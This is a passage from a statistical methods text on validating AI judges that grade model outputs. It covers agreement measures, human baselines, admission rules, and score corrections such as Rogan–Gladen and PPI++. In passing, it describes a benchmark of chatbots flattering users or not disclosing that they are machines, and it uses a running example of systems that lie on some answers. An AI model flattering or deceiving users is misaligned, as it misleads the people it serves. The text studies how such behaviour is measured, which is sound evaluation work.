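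Weighted kappa is also unreliable when nearly all marks are the same. For one quality in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting reasoning from court judgments, the ratings matched exactly on 78.6% of 28 items and never differed by more than a point, but the weighted kappa was −0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) follows the same idea and works for any number of raters, which is the reason *Tiny Moves* (2026) gives for choosing it. It is one minus the average disagreement within items (Dₒ) divided by the average disagreement between marks drawn at random from the whole pool (Dₑ):

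α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

The evaluator chooses how alpha measures disagreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) fits the measure to the type of rating and also uses alpha to check whether a judge rates consistently across runs. When disagreement is measured by the squared gap between ratings, alpha is 0.71 for the four answers. For the 1,000 transcripts it is 0.57, the same as kappa, and it is just as sensitive to rare positives. Alpha also has a problem of its own when an evaluator calculates a single value for a judge and several people together, because good agreement among the people can hide a judge whose ratings differ from theirs.

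The choice of statistic sometimes makes little difference. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found broadly similar patterns with correlation, kappa and alpha across seven judges. It also found that none of these statistics helped much to explain why judges and people disagreed.

### Comparing the judge with a second human

A kappa of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the task is, so evaluators usually compare it with a human baseline, which is the same statistic calculated between two human raters. If trained people only reach 0.75 with each other, it is unreasonable to expect 0.95 from an automated judge. The next section examines fixed pass marks.

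*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison for a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or failing to disclose that they are machines. Six annotators labelled 90 replies, with two annotators per reply. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and the annotators, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

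Huang and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. A standard approximation gives about 0.62 to 0.90 for the human figure and, at best, 0.60 to 0.82 for the judge's. The judge could therefore be as good as a second annotator or clearly worse. A second study, with 180 new replies, found a slightly larger gap (0.65 against 0.73). It also split the results by rule, with 20 replies for each. The judge matched the annotators on 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal details but only 70% of those about flattery, where the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time. Twenty replies is a very small sample, but a gap of that size is a good reason not to rely on the pooled figure for every rule.

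In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, all five experts labelled the same 135 items for each of three scores. The paper reports intervals and compares the judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of experts.

| Score | Labels | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a published formula | 135 | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
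| Scientific validity | 892 checks on 135 items | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| Recovering a hidden law (weighted) | 135 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

The judge falls within the human range on all three, though only barely for validity. A range is a lenient standard, because one careless expert lowers its bottom end.

The comparison also favours the judge because the paper compares the judge with the majority label of the five experts, but compares the experts with one another. Suppose each expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no items, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 82% of items. The majority of five is right on 99%, so a judge that is also right on 90% would agree with it on 89%, and would appear better than the experts when it is only as good as they are. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four would be fairer. The paper does report kappas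 of 0.66 to 0.88 between the judges and individual experts, which is closer to a like-for-like comparison.

The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement even more than this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. In one study, the same judge scored 83% when it only had to match any one of the experts, and 51% when it had to match the majority.

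### The case for balanced accuracy, and for kappa

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that evaluators should choose the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, or equivalently the highest J, because the judge is used to compare how often different systems misbehave. If the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the difference between the shares it flags is J times the difference between their true rates. With a J of 0.49, a real difference of 10 percentage points is measured as 4.9. J also doesn't depend on the share of positives in the validation set, while kappa can fall towards zero when positives are rare. They consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the true labels are known.

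In one of their examples, two judges grade 1,000 items, of which 8.3% are violations. The last row of the table is calculated here from their counts.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 90% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Judge 1 has the higher J, but Judge 2 has the higher percent agreement and kappa. In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked systems best in 75% of cases, against 68% for percent agreement. The simulation didn't include kappa. It also drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing, which isn't typical of the judges people choose between.

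A bigger problem is that J measures how much of a real difference the judge preserves, but not how much noise its false alarms add. In another of the paper's examples, 20% of items are violations. One judge has a J of 0.225 and flags 7% of the items; the other has a J of 0.20, flags 4% and raises no false alarms. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. But the random noise in a flagged share q is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.255 for the first judge and 0.196 for the second. Dividing J by the noise gives 0.88 and 1.02. For two systems with violation rates near 20%, the judge with the lower J would therefore detect a given difference with about a quarter fewer items. In the 8.3% example, the same calculation gives the two judges almost equal results. J is the right guide when the evaluation has so many items that noise hardly matters, but it is less certain to identify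 the better judge when there are fewer items.

Kappa doesn't require either set of labels to be the truth, so it suits the human baseline, where neither annotator is the reference, and the many validation sets whose labels are just another person's opinion. It also takes account of how common false alarms are in the set it is computed on, which is useful if that set has the same mix of items as the evaluation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa because its authors expected mostly negative labels, although Collot and colleagues advise against kappa in that situation.

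J is better than kappa for comparing judges on a yes-or-no property with trustworthy labels, and it also matters for correcting their scores, as a later section explains. Kappa is better for comparing a judge with a second human on the same items. Publishing the four-cell table takes little extra work and lets readers calculate both.

### Correct rankings from inaccurate scores

A judge that agrees poorly with people can still rank systems correctly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared automated graders with human graders on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One grader was a program that accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer word for word. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.64 (on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa), and it scored every model 10 to 22 points too low. Yet its ranking of the models had a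 correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, because it was too strict with all of them. The best language-model judges' scores were still up to 5 points off.

The models that Thakur and colleagues studied are now old, but Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with recent ones. They had three judges from different companies grade the same replies from 26 models and three further variants of one of them. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.96 or more, but GPT-5.4 flagged more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every model, by 2 to 13 points. The comparison used no human labels, so it shows that the judges rank models similarly but not whether they rank them correctly.

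High rank correlations are also easier to reach when systems' scores are far apart, and the violation rates in this study ran from about 14% to 68%. Models with similar rates can still swap ranks when the judge changes. Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer violations than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge (30.7% against 33.1%), but more when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge (32.4% against 30.1%).

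## Rules for deciding whether a judge is good enough

An admission rule determines whether a judge's verdicts count towards a score, based on the judge's measured agreement with human raters. Evaluators have proposed four main kinds. The first is a fixed threshold, which testing agencies use for automated essay scoring. The second requires the judge to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The third requires the judge to represent a group of raters better than one of its members does. The fourth requires the group's agreement to stay nearly the same when the judge replaces a member.

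### Fixed thresholds from educational testing

Testing companies were scoring student essays by computer well before language models could grade them, and they needed rules for when to trust the results. One set comes from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a report on automated scoring in that year's state reading and writing tests, takes three criteria from it:

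- The quadratic weighted kappa between the scoring engine and the human scores is at least 0.70.
- This kappa is no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference is no more than 0.15 in either direction. This is the gap between the engine's average score and the human average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

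On one third-grade question, marked from 0 to 2, the human markers' average score was 0.81 and the engine's was 0.91. The standard deviation was about 0.76, so the standardised difference was 0.13 (0.10 ÷ 0.76), and the engine narrowly passed.

For short answers, the Texas Education Agency compared the engine with the agreement between human raters, and required its rate of exact agreement to be within 5.25 percentage points of theirs. For essays, the agency used the fixed threshold of 0.70, because an essay's final mark is the sum of two raters' scores and there is no second human total to compare it with. The limit on the mean difference applied to both short answers and essays. Because an engine could meet all these criteria and still mark one group of students too low, the agency also reported results by sex, ethnicity, economic disadvantage and whether students were still learning English.

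The engine scored about 9.7 million answers. Humans also scored about 28% of them without seeing the engine's scores, and the human scores replaced the engine's. An answer went to a human if it was in a random sample of about 10%, if the engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth, or if the engine marked it as unusual, for example because it contained many unfamiliar words. The agency approved the engine for each question but used human scores for many of the answers the engine was most likely to get wrong.

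Fixed thresholds are easy to state in advance and hard to relax once the results are known. However, the same score can reflect very different performance. On one fourth-grade essay task, marked from 0 to 6 for ideas, the engine's weighted kappa was 0.88, far above the threshold, but it gave the exact human mark only 48% of the time and missed by more than a point on 10.6% of essays. Defenders of thresholds can reply that kappa is only one of several checks, and that human review catches some of the remaining errors.

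A fixed threshold is also harder to meet on some questions than on others. *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process* (Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues, 2012) compared 87 essay questions and found that an engine agreed with human scores more often on questions where human raters agreed with each other more often (a correlation of 0.73). An engine can therefore fail because people find a question hard to mark consistently. Setting the threshold relative to the agreement between human raters allows for this, but it also makes the threshold easier to meet when the raters are careless.

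### Likeness to human raters

In the study of 54 judges described earlier, Han and colleagues applied a second test to the 36 judges that had passed the correlation threshold. It compared each judge's agreement with three human graders to the graders' agreement with one another, which had an average kappa of 0.801. For each judge, they averaged its kappas with the three graders, subtracted this human average, and divided by the standard deviation of the three human kappas. A judge passed if it was no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Twenty-three judges were within one standard deviation and four were above that range, so 27 passed.

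The reasoning is that a judge is much like one more rater if it agrees with each rater about as well as the raters agree with each other. The rule also avoids the unfair comparison with a majority label.

This rule's weakness is that it calculates the standard deviation from only three human kappas. If they are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.008 and a judge at 0.78 fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.08, and a judge at 0.73 passes. The baseline is uncertain too. Han and colleagues give it as 0.801 but let it vary with the judge under test, and the results they list fit a baseline near 0.78 and a standard deviation near 0.025. With that standard deviation and a baseline of 0.801, only about 13 of the 27 judges would pass.

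With other cut-offs, 18 judges passed at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96 standard deviations. Resampling the answers many times and recalculating both kappas each time would give a better margin, because it would reflect the amount of data. The human baseline is more convincing than most, since annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot before their grades counted.

### The alternative annotator test

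Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, start from the choice that evaluators usually face, which is whether to use a judge or hire another rater. Their test requires at least three people who have labelled the same items, and they recommend 50 to 100 items. It has five steps:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, measure how close the judge's label is to the remaining raters' labels, and how close the excluded rater's label is.
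2. Calculate two "advantage probabilities": the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the excluded rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon), for the money and effort the judge saves. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
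4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for multiple tests, since each test is another chance of a false win.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters the judge beats. The judge passes at 0.5 or more.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a benchmark of law exam questions. Three legal experts marked 50 answers on a scale of 0 to 10. The judge combined three language models by taking the lowest of their marks. The researchers set ε to 0, so the judge received no allowance.

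| Excluded expert | Judge closer | Expert closer | Difference in shares | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 36 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Expert 2 | 34 | 16 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Expert 3 | 37 | 13 | 0.48 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |

With expert 2 excluded, the judge was closer to the other two experts' average on 34 of the 50 answers. The judge's share is therefore 0.68 and expert 2's is 0.32, a difference of 0.36. Counting each answer as +1 or −1 gives a standard deviation of 0.94, so the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is 0.94 ÷ √50, or 0.133. The judge's lead is 2.7 times the standard error. If the judge and expert were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about five times in 1,000 (p = 0.005). The correction multiplies the largest of the three p-values by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83, which gives 0.009. All three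 corrected values are below the usual limit of 0.05, so the winning rate is 1.

The test can pass an uninformative judge when one label dominates. Calderon and colleagues used a set of machine-written summaries in which 89% had a majority mark of 5 out of 5 for factual consistency. A judge that always answered 5 would tie with the raters on about that share. Even if a rater won all the other items, the gap would be 0.11, which is within the expert allowance of 0.2, so the judge would pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

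The allowance, ε, is harder to defend. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. The suggested values lie between these limits, where the choice of ε can decide the result. The highest are for judges that replace experts, although expert tasks are often the ones where mistakes do most harm. An ε of 0 is the better default for a judge whose verdicts enter a published score, because low cost is not evidence of accuracy. A positive ε may still be reasonable if a slightly worse judge is far cheaper, and researchers may set it lower where mistakes do more harm.

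### Equivalence testing

A study that finds no significant difference between a judge and a person may be too small to detect one. Equivalence testing instead starts by assuming that they differ. The evaluator chooses a margin, and the judge passes only if the data show that the difference is smaller than that margin.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, replaced one person at a time with the language model GPT-4o mini, and recalculated alpha. They based the margin on the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people. As a control, they replaced people's labels with random ones.

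| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate films from 1 to 5 | Rate the truth of statements about COVID-19 |
| People per group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He et al. conclude that models can replace people more readily when rating tastes than when checking facts. That may be true, but the PolitiFact result is weak evidence for it. The model changed alpha by only 0.002 there, and it failed because the measurements varied too much to rule out a larger change. Even random labels would have passed with precise enough measurements. They lowered alpha by only 0.008, less than a quarter of the margin, because one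 bad rater among 43 has little effect on the group.

On MovieLens, random labels lowered alpha by 0.035, more than the margin, so the test could at least distinguish the model from a useless rater. But the p-values tended to fall as the researchers drew more resamples from the same 100 films. Extra resamples add no new information about the raters, so they shouldn't make it easier for a judge to pass.

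Equivalence testing can avoid both faults. Evaluators can compare the judge with each person directly, so that the size of the group doesn't hide a bad judge, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of items. They can also drop the upper limit, so that a judge doesn't fail for exceeding human agreement.

### When matching a rater is a low bar

The main objection to all three comparisons with people is that a judge can pass them easily when the people are poor raters. Calderon and colleagues reply that their test protects against this, because noisy raters make the results vary so much that a judge is unlikely to win. This is true for a judge no better than the raters when ε is 0, but it can fail when a positive ε gives the judge an allowance.

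Suppose three raters and a judge all label items "good" or "bad" by tossing a coin. When the test sets one rater aside, the judge and that rater give the same label on half the items, which are ties. The other two raters disagree on half of the remaining items, so these are ties too. That leaves a quarter of the items, and the judge and the rater each win half of them. The average difference is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error on 100 items is 0.05. If the permitted gap ε is 0.2, that is four standard errors, so the judge would nearly always pass.

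Setting ε to 0 stops the coin-tossing judge from passing, but a useless judge can still pass when the marks are numerical. Suppose three equally strict raters' marks correlate at only 0.2 with one another, and a judge gives every answer the raters' overall average mark without reading it. If the marks follow a bell curve, this judge is closer to the other two raters than the excluded rater is on about 62% of answers, because the excluded rater's marks contain random errors and the judge's do not. With 200 answers, the judge would usually pass.

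The evidence for the law exam judge is much stronger. The experts' marks correlated at 0.70, and under the same assumptions a constant mark would beat each expert on only about 40% of answers. The real judge beat them on 68% to 74%, so it almost certainly picked up differences in quality. However, Fan and colleagues also report a weighted kappa of only 0.49 between the experts. A kappa so far below the correlation suggests that some experts marked more strictly than others. This helps a judge of middling strictness, because strict and lenient experts both end up far from the others' average.

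The best defence of replaceability is that the evaluator would otherwise have hired one of these raters. If the judge agrees with the group at least as closely as that rater does, using it makes the score no worse. This is a good reason to choose the judge over the rater, but it doesn't show that either measures the target property. If the raters' own verdicts weren't good enough for the score, a judge that matches them isn't either. The three law students described earlier, who agreed little better than chance, could not have validated a judge of individual answers under any of these rules.

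Human raters should also be tested on items with known answers. Foltz and colleagues, who worked for the testing company Pearson, wrote that agreement with human raters is "seldom sufficient" for evaluating a scoring engine. They recommend also comparing the engine's scores with results from other tests of the same skill, including tests that students take later.

### Small samples and reused items

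A judge can also pass or fail by luck. The judge that graded systems A and B had a sensitivity of 0.80, but this was measured on only 50 lies, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. If the rule requires 0.75, the judge passes on the estimate but fails on the lower end of the interval. Using the lower end is safer, but a judge with a measured sensitivity of 0.80 would need to be tested on about 250 lies to pass. At a lying rate of 25%, experts would have to read about 1,000 answers to find that many.

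The main risk of using a small sample in the alternative annotator test is that a good judge will fail. With 50 answers and ε at 0, the law exam judge needed at least 32 wins against each of the three experts, or 33 against two of them. A judge exactly as good as the experts would almost always have failed. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, most of the best judges began to pass with fewer than 100 items when ε was 0.2, but typically needed 100 to 150 when ε was 0.1.

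Luck affects measured accuracy more when evaluators try several versions of a judge and keep the best. Suppose a group writes ten versions of a judge's instructions, each giving the right verdict on 80% of items, with independent errors. On a test of 50 items, the best of the ten will typically score about 88%, but on new items it will drop back to about 80%.

Fan and colleagues revised their judge's instructions in a pilot study until they were satisfied with the results, then used the alternative annotator test to compare several models and combinations of models before adopting one. Their corrected p-values account for the three experts but not for the number of judges they tried. The judge's lead is large enough that the omission probably doesn't overturn the result, but a new set of expert-marked answers would be a better test.

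The usual protection is to divide the validation set in two. Evaluators develop the judge on one part and hold the other back until they have fixed both the judge and the admission rule. Any examples in the judge's instructions have to come from the development part. These examples can make a large difference. On the summaries dataset, no model passed Calderon and colleagues' test without examples, but two passed with four human-labelled examples. If a judge fails on the held-out items and the evaluators revise it in response, those items become development items and the next test needs new ones.

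The Texas Education Agency report shows how much the choice of test answers can matter. The contractor trained the engine on 70% of a set of human-scored answers, used 15% to combine its two internal models, and held out the last 15%. On one tenth-grade question, the engine matched the human score on 77.0% of the held-out answers, while human raters matched each other on 84.1%. The 7.1-point gap exceeded the limit of 5.25. On the full random sample the gap was 4.6 points, and the report concludes that every question met the criteria. But the contractor had used about a quarter of that sample to build the engine. The held-out answers were no harder than usual, since they came mainly from cases where two human raters had agreed. The failing result is therefore more believable for this question.

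### Setting the threshold from the decision

A judge can be good enough for one decision but not for another. The judge of A and B would flag 45% of answers from a system that lies half the time, and 27.5% from one that lies a quarter of the time. That is enough to rank the two systems, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both. But if a regulator wants to know whether a system lies on fewer than 5% of items, the raw share of flagged answers is no help, because this judge would flag 10% of answers from a system that never lies. Correcting the share for the judge's errors can help, but the result depends heavily on how precisely the evaluators know the judge's specificity.

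Decisions about single answers need the strictest rules. An essay-scoring engine that is right on average can still give a student the wrong mark, which is a good reason to send doubtful answers to people. When two systems are compared, random errors in single verdicts matter less because they partly average out over many items, but a consistent shift in one system's marks does not. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations, the most that the essay-scoring criteria allow, could reverse the order of two systems that are 0.10 apart.

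The researchers comparing A and B can therefore choose the minimum J for their judge based on how they will use the score. If they will act only on a real difference of at least 10 points, they could require the lower end of the interval for Youden's J to be at least 0.5, so that a 10-point difference still appears as 5 points or more in the judge's verdicts. Their judge would pass, with a J of 0.70 and an interval of about 0.58 to 0.82. They would also need to limit how far the judge's error rates may differ between the two systems. They can't check this from their four-cell table, because the table combines the answers from A and B.

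## When a judge's errors differ between the systems it compares

The researchers have to split the four-cell table by system to find out whether their judge's error rates differ between A and B. That leaves only 25 lies from each system. Even if the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, chance could make the two measured values differ by 0.2, so a real difference of that size could go unnoticed.

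A proxy has differential error if its error rates differ between the systems it compares. For example, a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, or it may accept more of one system's mistakes because that system writes more confidently. Differences much smaller than 0.2 can put two systems in the wrong order.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose A and B also take a test of mathematics problems, and a judge marks each solution correct or incorrect. A correct solution is now the "positive", so sensitivity is the share of correct solutions the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects.

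The raw score, the share of solutions the judge accepts, follows the formula given earlier for flagged lies:

raw score = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.540 | 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.5225 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 | 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125 |
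| Raw score | 0.580 | 0.635 |

B solves fewer problems than A but scores 5.5 points higher, mainly because the judge accepts a quarter of B's incorrect solutions but only a tenth of A's. Youden's J is 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, so this judge could pass a reasonable admission rule on either system.

If the error rates had been the same for both systems, the raw gap would have been J times the real one, so the order could not have reversed. By the same formula, differential error can shift the raw gap by no more than the difference between the systems in sensitivity or in specificity, whichever is larger. Here specificity differs by 15 points, so only a raw gap above 15 points would have settled the order.

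### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The divisor is J. With each system's own error rates, the correction recovers the truth:

- A: (0.580 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 0.60
- B: (0.635 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.55

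Measuring the judge's error rates on one system and using them for all the others can make a comparison less accurate, although it saves expert labels. Applying A's rates to B gives (0.635 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or about 0.67, which puts B 6.9 points ahead of A. This is worse than the raw gap of 5.5 points. The shared correction subtracts the same amount from both scores, which doesn't change the gap, and then divides both by 0.80, which widens it.

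Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that comes from borrowing another system's rates:

error = (true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity) ÷ borrowed J

Each difference is the system's own rate minus the borrowed one. For B, the formula gives (0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.15) ÷ 0.80, or 0.119, which is the gap between 0.55 and 0.669. Because the formula divides by J, even a small mismatch causes a large error when the judge is weak.

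### The uncertainty of a corrected score

The correction is exact only if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly, but in practice they are estimated from a validation set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval for the corrected score, calculated by combining the uncertainties in the raw score, sensitivity and specificity and dividing the total by J. In a simulation with 1,000 judged answers and 200 expert labels, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected 95% interval contained it about 95% of the time.

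The paper also recommends choosing which answers to label. An evaluator first labels about ten correct and ten incorrect answers to see which kind of error the judge makes more often, then uses the remaining labels where they will narrow the interval most.

But if experts are going to label answers anyway, their labels could be used to estimate the score directly. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the paper's formula implies that the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the plain average of the same number of expert labels only if J is above about 0.71, even with unlimited judged answers. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, reached that threshold. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

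### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' average and uses the judge only to adjust it. The version called PPI++ calculates:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the validation set)

Suppose experts read 100 random solutions from A and mark 57 correct. The judge accepts 55 of the same 100, but 58% of 1,000 other solutions from A. The validation set of 100 was probably slightly harder for A than usual, so the experts' figure should be raised by a fraction of the judge's 0.03 difference. The weight λ (lambda) is that fraction. Its best value here is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 0.57 + 0.72 × 0.03, or about 0.59.

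PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With a large judged set, the best value is approximately:

λ = true rate × (1 − true rate) × J ÷ (raw score × (1 − raw score))

As J falls towards 0, so does λ, and the estimate approaches the experts' average. A useless judge therefore does little harm. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its estimates become very unstable when J is near 0.

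The next table shows the 95% margins for A and B in percentage points, if experts read 100 solutions from each system and the judge alone grades another 1,000.

| Method | A's score | B's score | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | ±9.6 | ±9.8 | ±13.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates | ±8.3 | ±10.2 | ±13.2 |
| PPI++ | ±6.3 | ±7.1 | ±9.4 |

Rogan–Gladen is hardly better than ignoring the judge, and for B it is slightly worse. PPI++ is clearly better, but its margin of error is still too wide to detect a 5-point gap.

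Chen and colleagues prove that Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than prediction-powered inference when the judge is imperfect and the validation set is a random sample of the items under evaluation. In their simulations with a J of 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The researchers also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 414 to 494 human votes per pair and treating 10% of them as the validation set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide and so nearly useless. But the 40 to 50 human votes in each validation set would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide, so these judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, added no precision even with PPI++.

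Rogan–Gladen does have one advantage, which is that it takes only the judge's error rates from the validation set. Suppose the evaluators deliberately choose mostly incorrect solutions for A's validation set to study the judge's mistakes, so that only 30% are correct. If they then treat the set as a random sample, PPI++ will put A's score below 0.50, because it starts from the experts' average of 0.30. Rogan–Gladen will still give 0.60. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

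PPI++ needs a random sample of each system's own answers, while Rogan–Gladen needs error rates that stay the same from the validation set to the evaluation. Evaluators can guarantee a random sample but not constant error rates, so PPI++ is the better default for comparing systems. It loses this advantage if the systems share a validation set. Fiedler shows that PPI++ then has to set λ to 1 ÷ J to avoid bias, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

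### Fiedler's diagnostics and the biology questions

Fiedler proposes two checks before anyone trusts a corrected comparison. Evaluators should measure J separately for each system, to see whether the judge is good enough for a stable correction. They should also report ΔJ, the difference between the two values, with its interval. If that interval excludes 0, they cannot justify applying one system's error rates to the other.

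His simulations compared two systems with a true gap of 5 points. He set J at 0.3 for one system and raised ΔJ from 0 to 0.3. The bias of the shared Rogan–Gladen correction grew steadily and eventually exceeded that of the raw scores. When he instead held ΔJ at 0.05, the shared correction's intervals missed the true gap too often even at moderate values of J. Coverage with PPI++ stayed close to the intended 95% in both cases, but the simulated data matched PPI++'s assumptions well, which made the test favourable to it.

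He then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small language models, to multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key. One third of the questions formed the validation set, and the rest formed the test set.

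On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. These are the results with Mistral Large:

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true) | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge score | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
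| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++ | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The raw scores put the weaker model ahead. The shared correction more than doubled the error, and its interval still lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference threefold, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

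Fiedler attributes the PPI++ error to poor judge quality, but the split of the questions probably contributed too. The judge's J for Gemma 3 is only 0.09, so PPI++ gives it almost no weight, and the resulting estimate is close to Gemma 3's accuracy on the validation questions. The other judge produced nearly the same PPI++ difference (+0.137), which suggests that the two models happened to be further apart in accuracy on those questions than on the test.

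Some of the judges' apparent errors may also come from the task they were given. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers, but only 1–3% of Qwen's. If Gemma 3 often reached the right answer with incomplete reasoning, the judges were following their instructions when they rejected those answers, even though the rejections count as errors against the answer key. Either way, the verdicts would mislead an evaluator who used them as accuracy scores.

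Fiedler also tested mathematics, law and engineering. With two judges, this makes eight comparisons, and the table below summarises his intervals for them.

| Method | Intervals that missed the true difference | Median width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 6 of 8 | 0.08 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 6 of 8 | 0.19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, own error rates (twice the labels) | 0 of 8 | 0.39 |
| PPI++ | 1 of 8 | 0.18 |
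| PPI++ (twice the labels) | 2 of 8 | 0.11 |

There were only eight comparisons, and they weren't independent because both judges graded the same answers. Even so, PPI++ did much better than the shared correction with the same number of labels. The raw scores were almost exactly right in two comparisons, but only because the judge had overrated or underrated both models by similar amounts.

### When the diagnostics look good

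A comparison can fail even when J and ΔJ don't indicate a problem, as happened on the mathematics questions. The two models were practically tied, with a true difference of +0.003. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for ΔJ included 0 with both judges. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw difference was −0.046 and the shared correction made it −0.089. With the other judge, the figures were −0.038 and −0.057. All four intervals excluded 0, so either method would have reported a clear winner. The PPI++ estimates were within about 0.01 of the true difference.

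Fiedler therefore describes the diagnostics as warning signals rather than acceptance criteria. An interval can include 0 simply because the validation set is small. ΔJ also has a more serious weakness, because it adds the difference in sensitivity to the difference in specificity, and the two can cancel.

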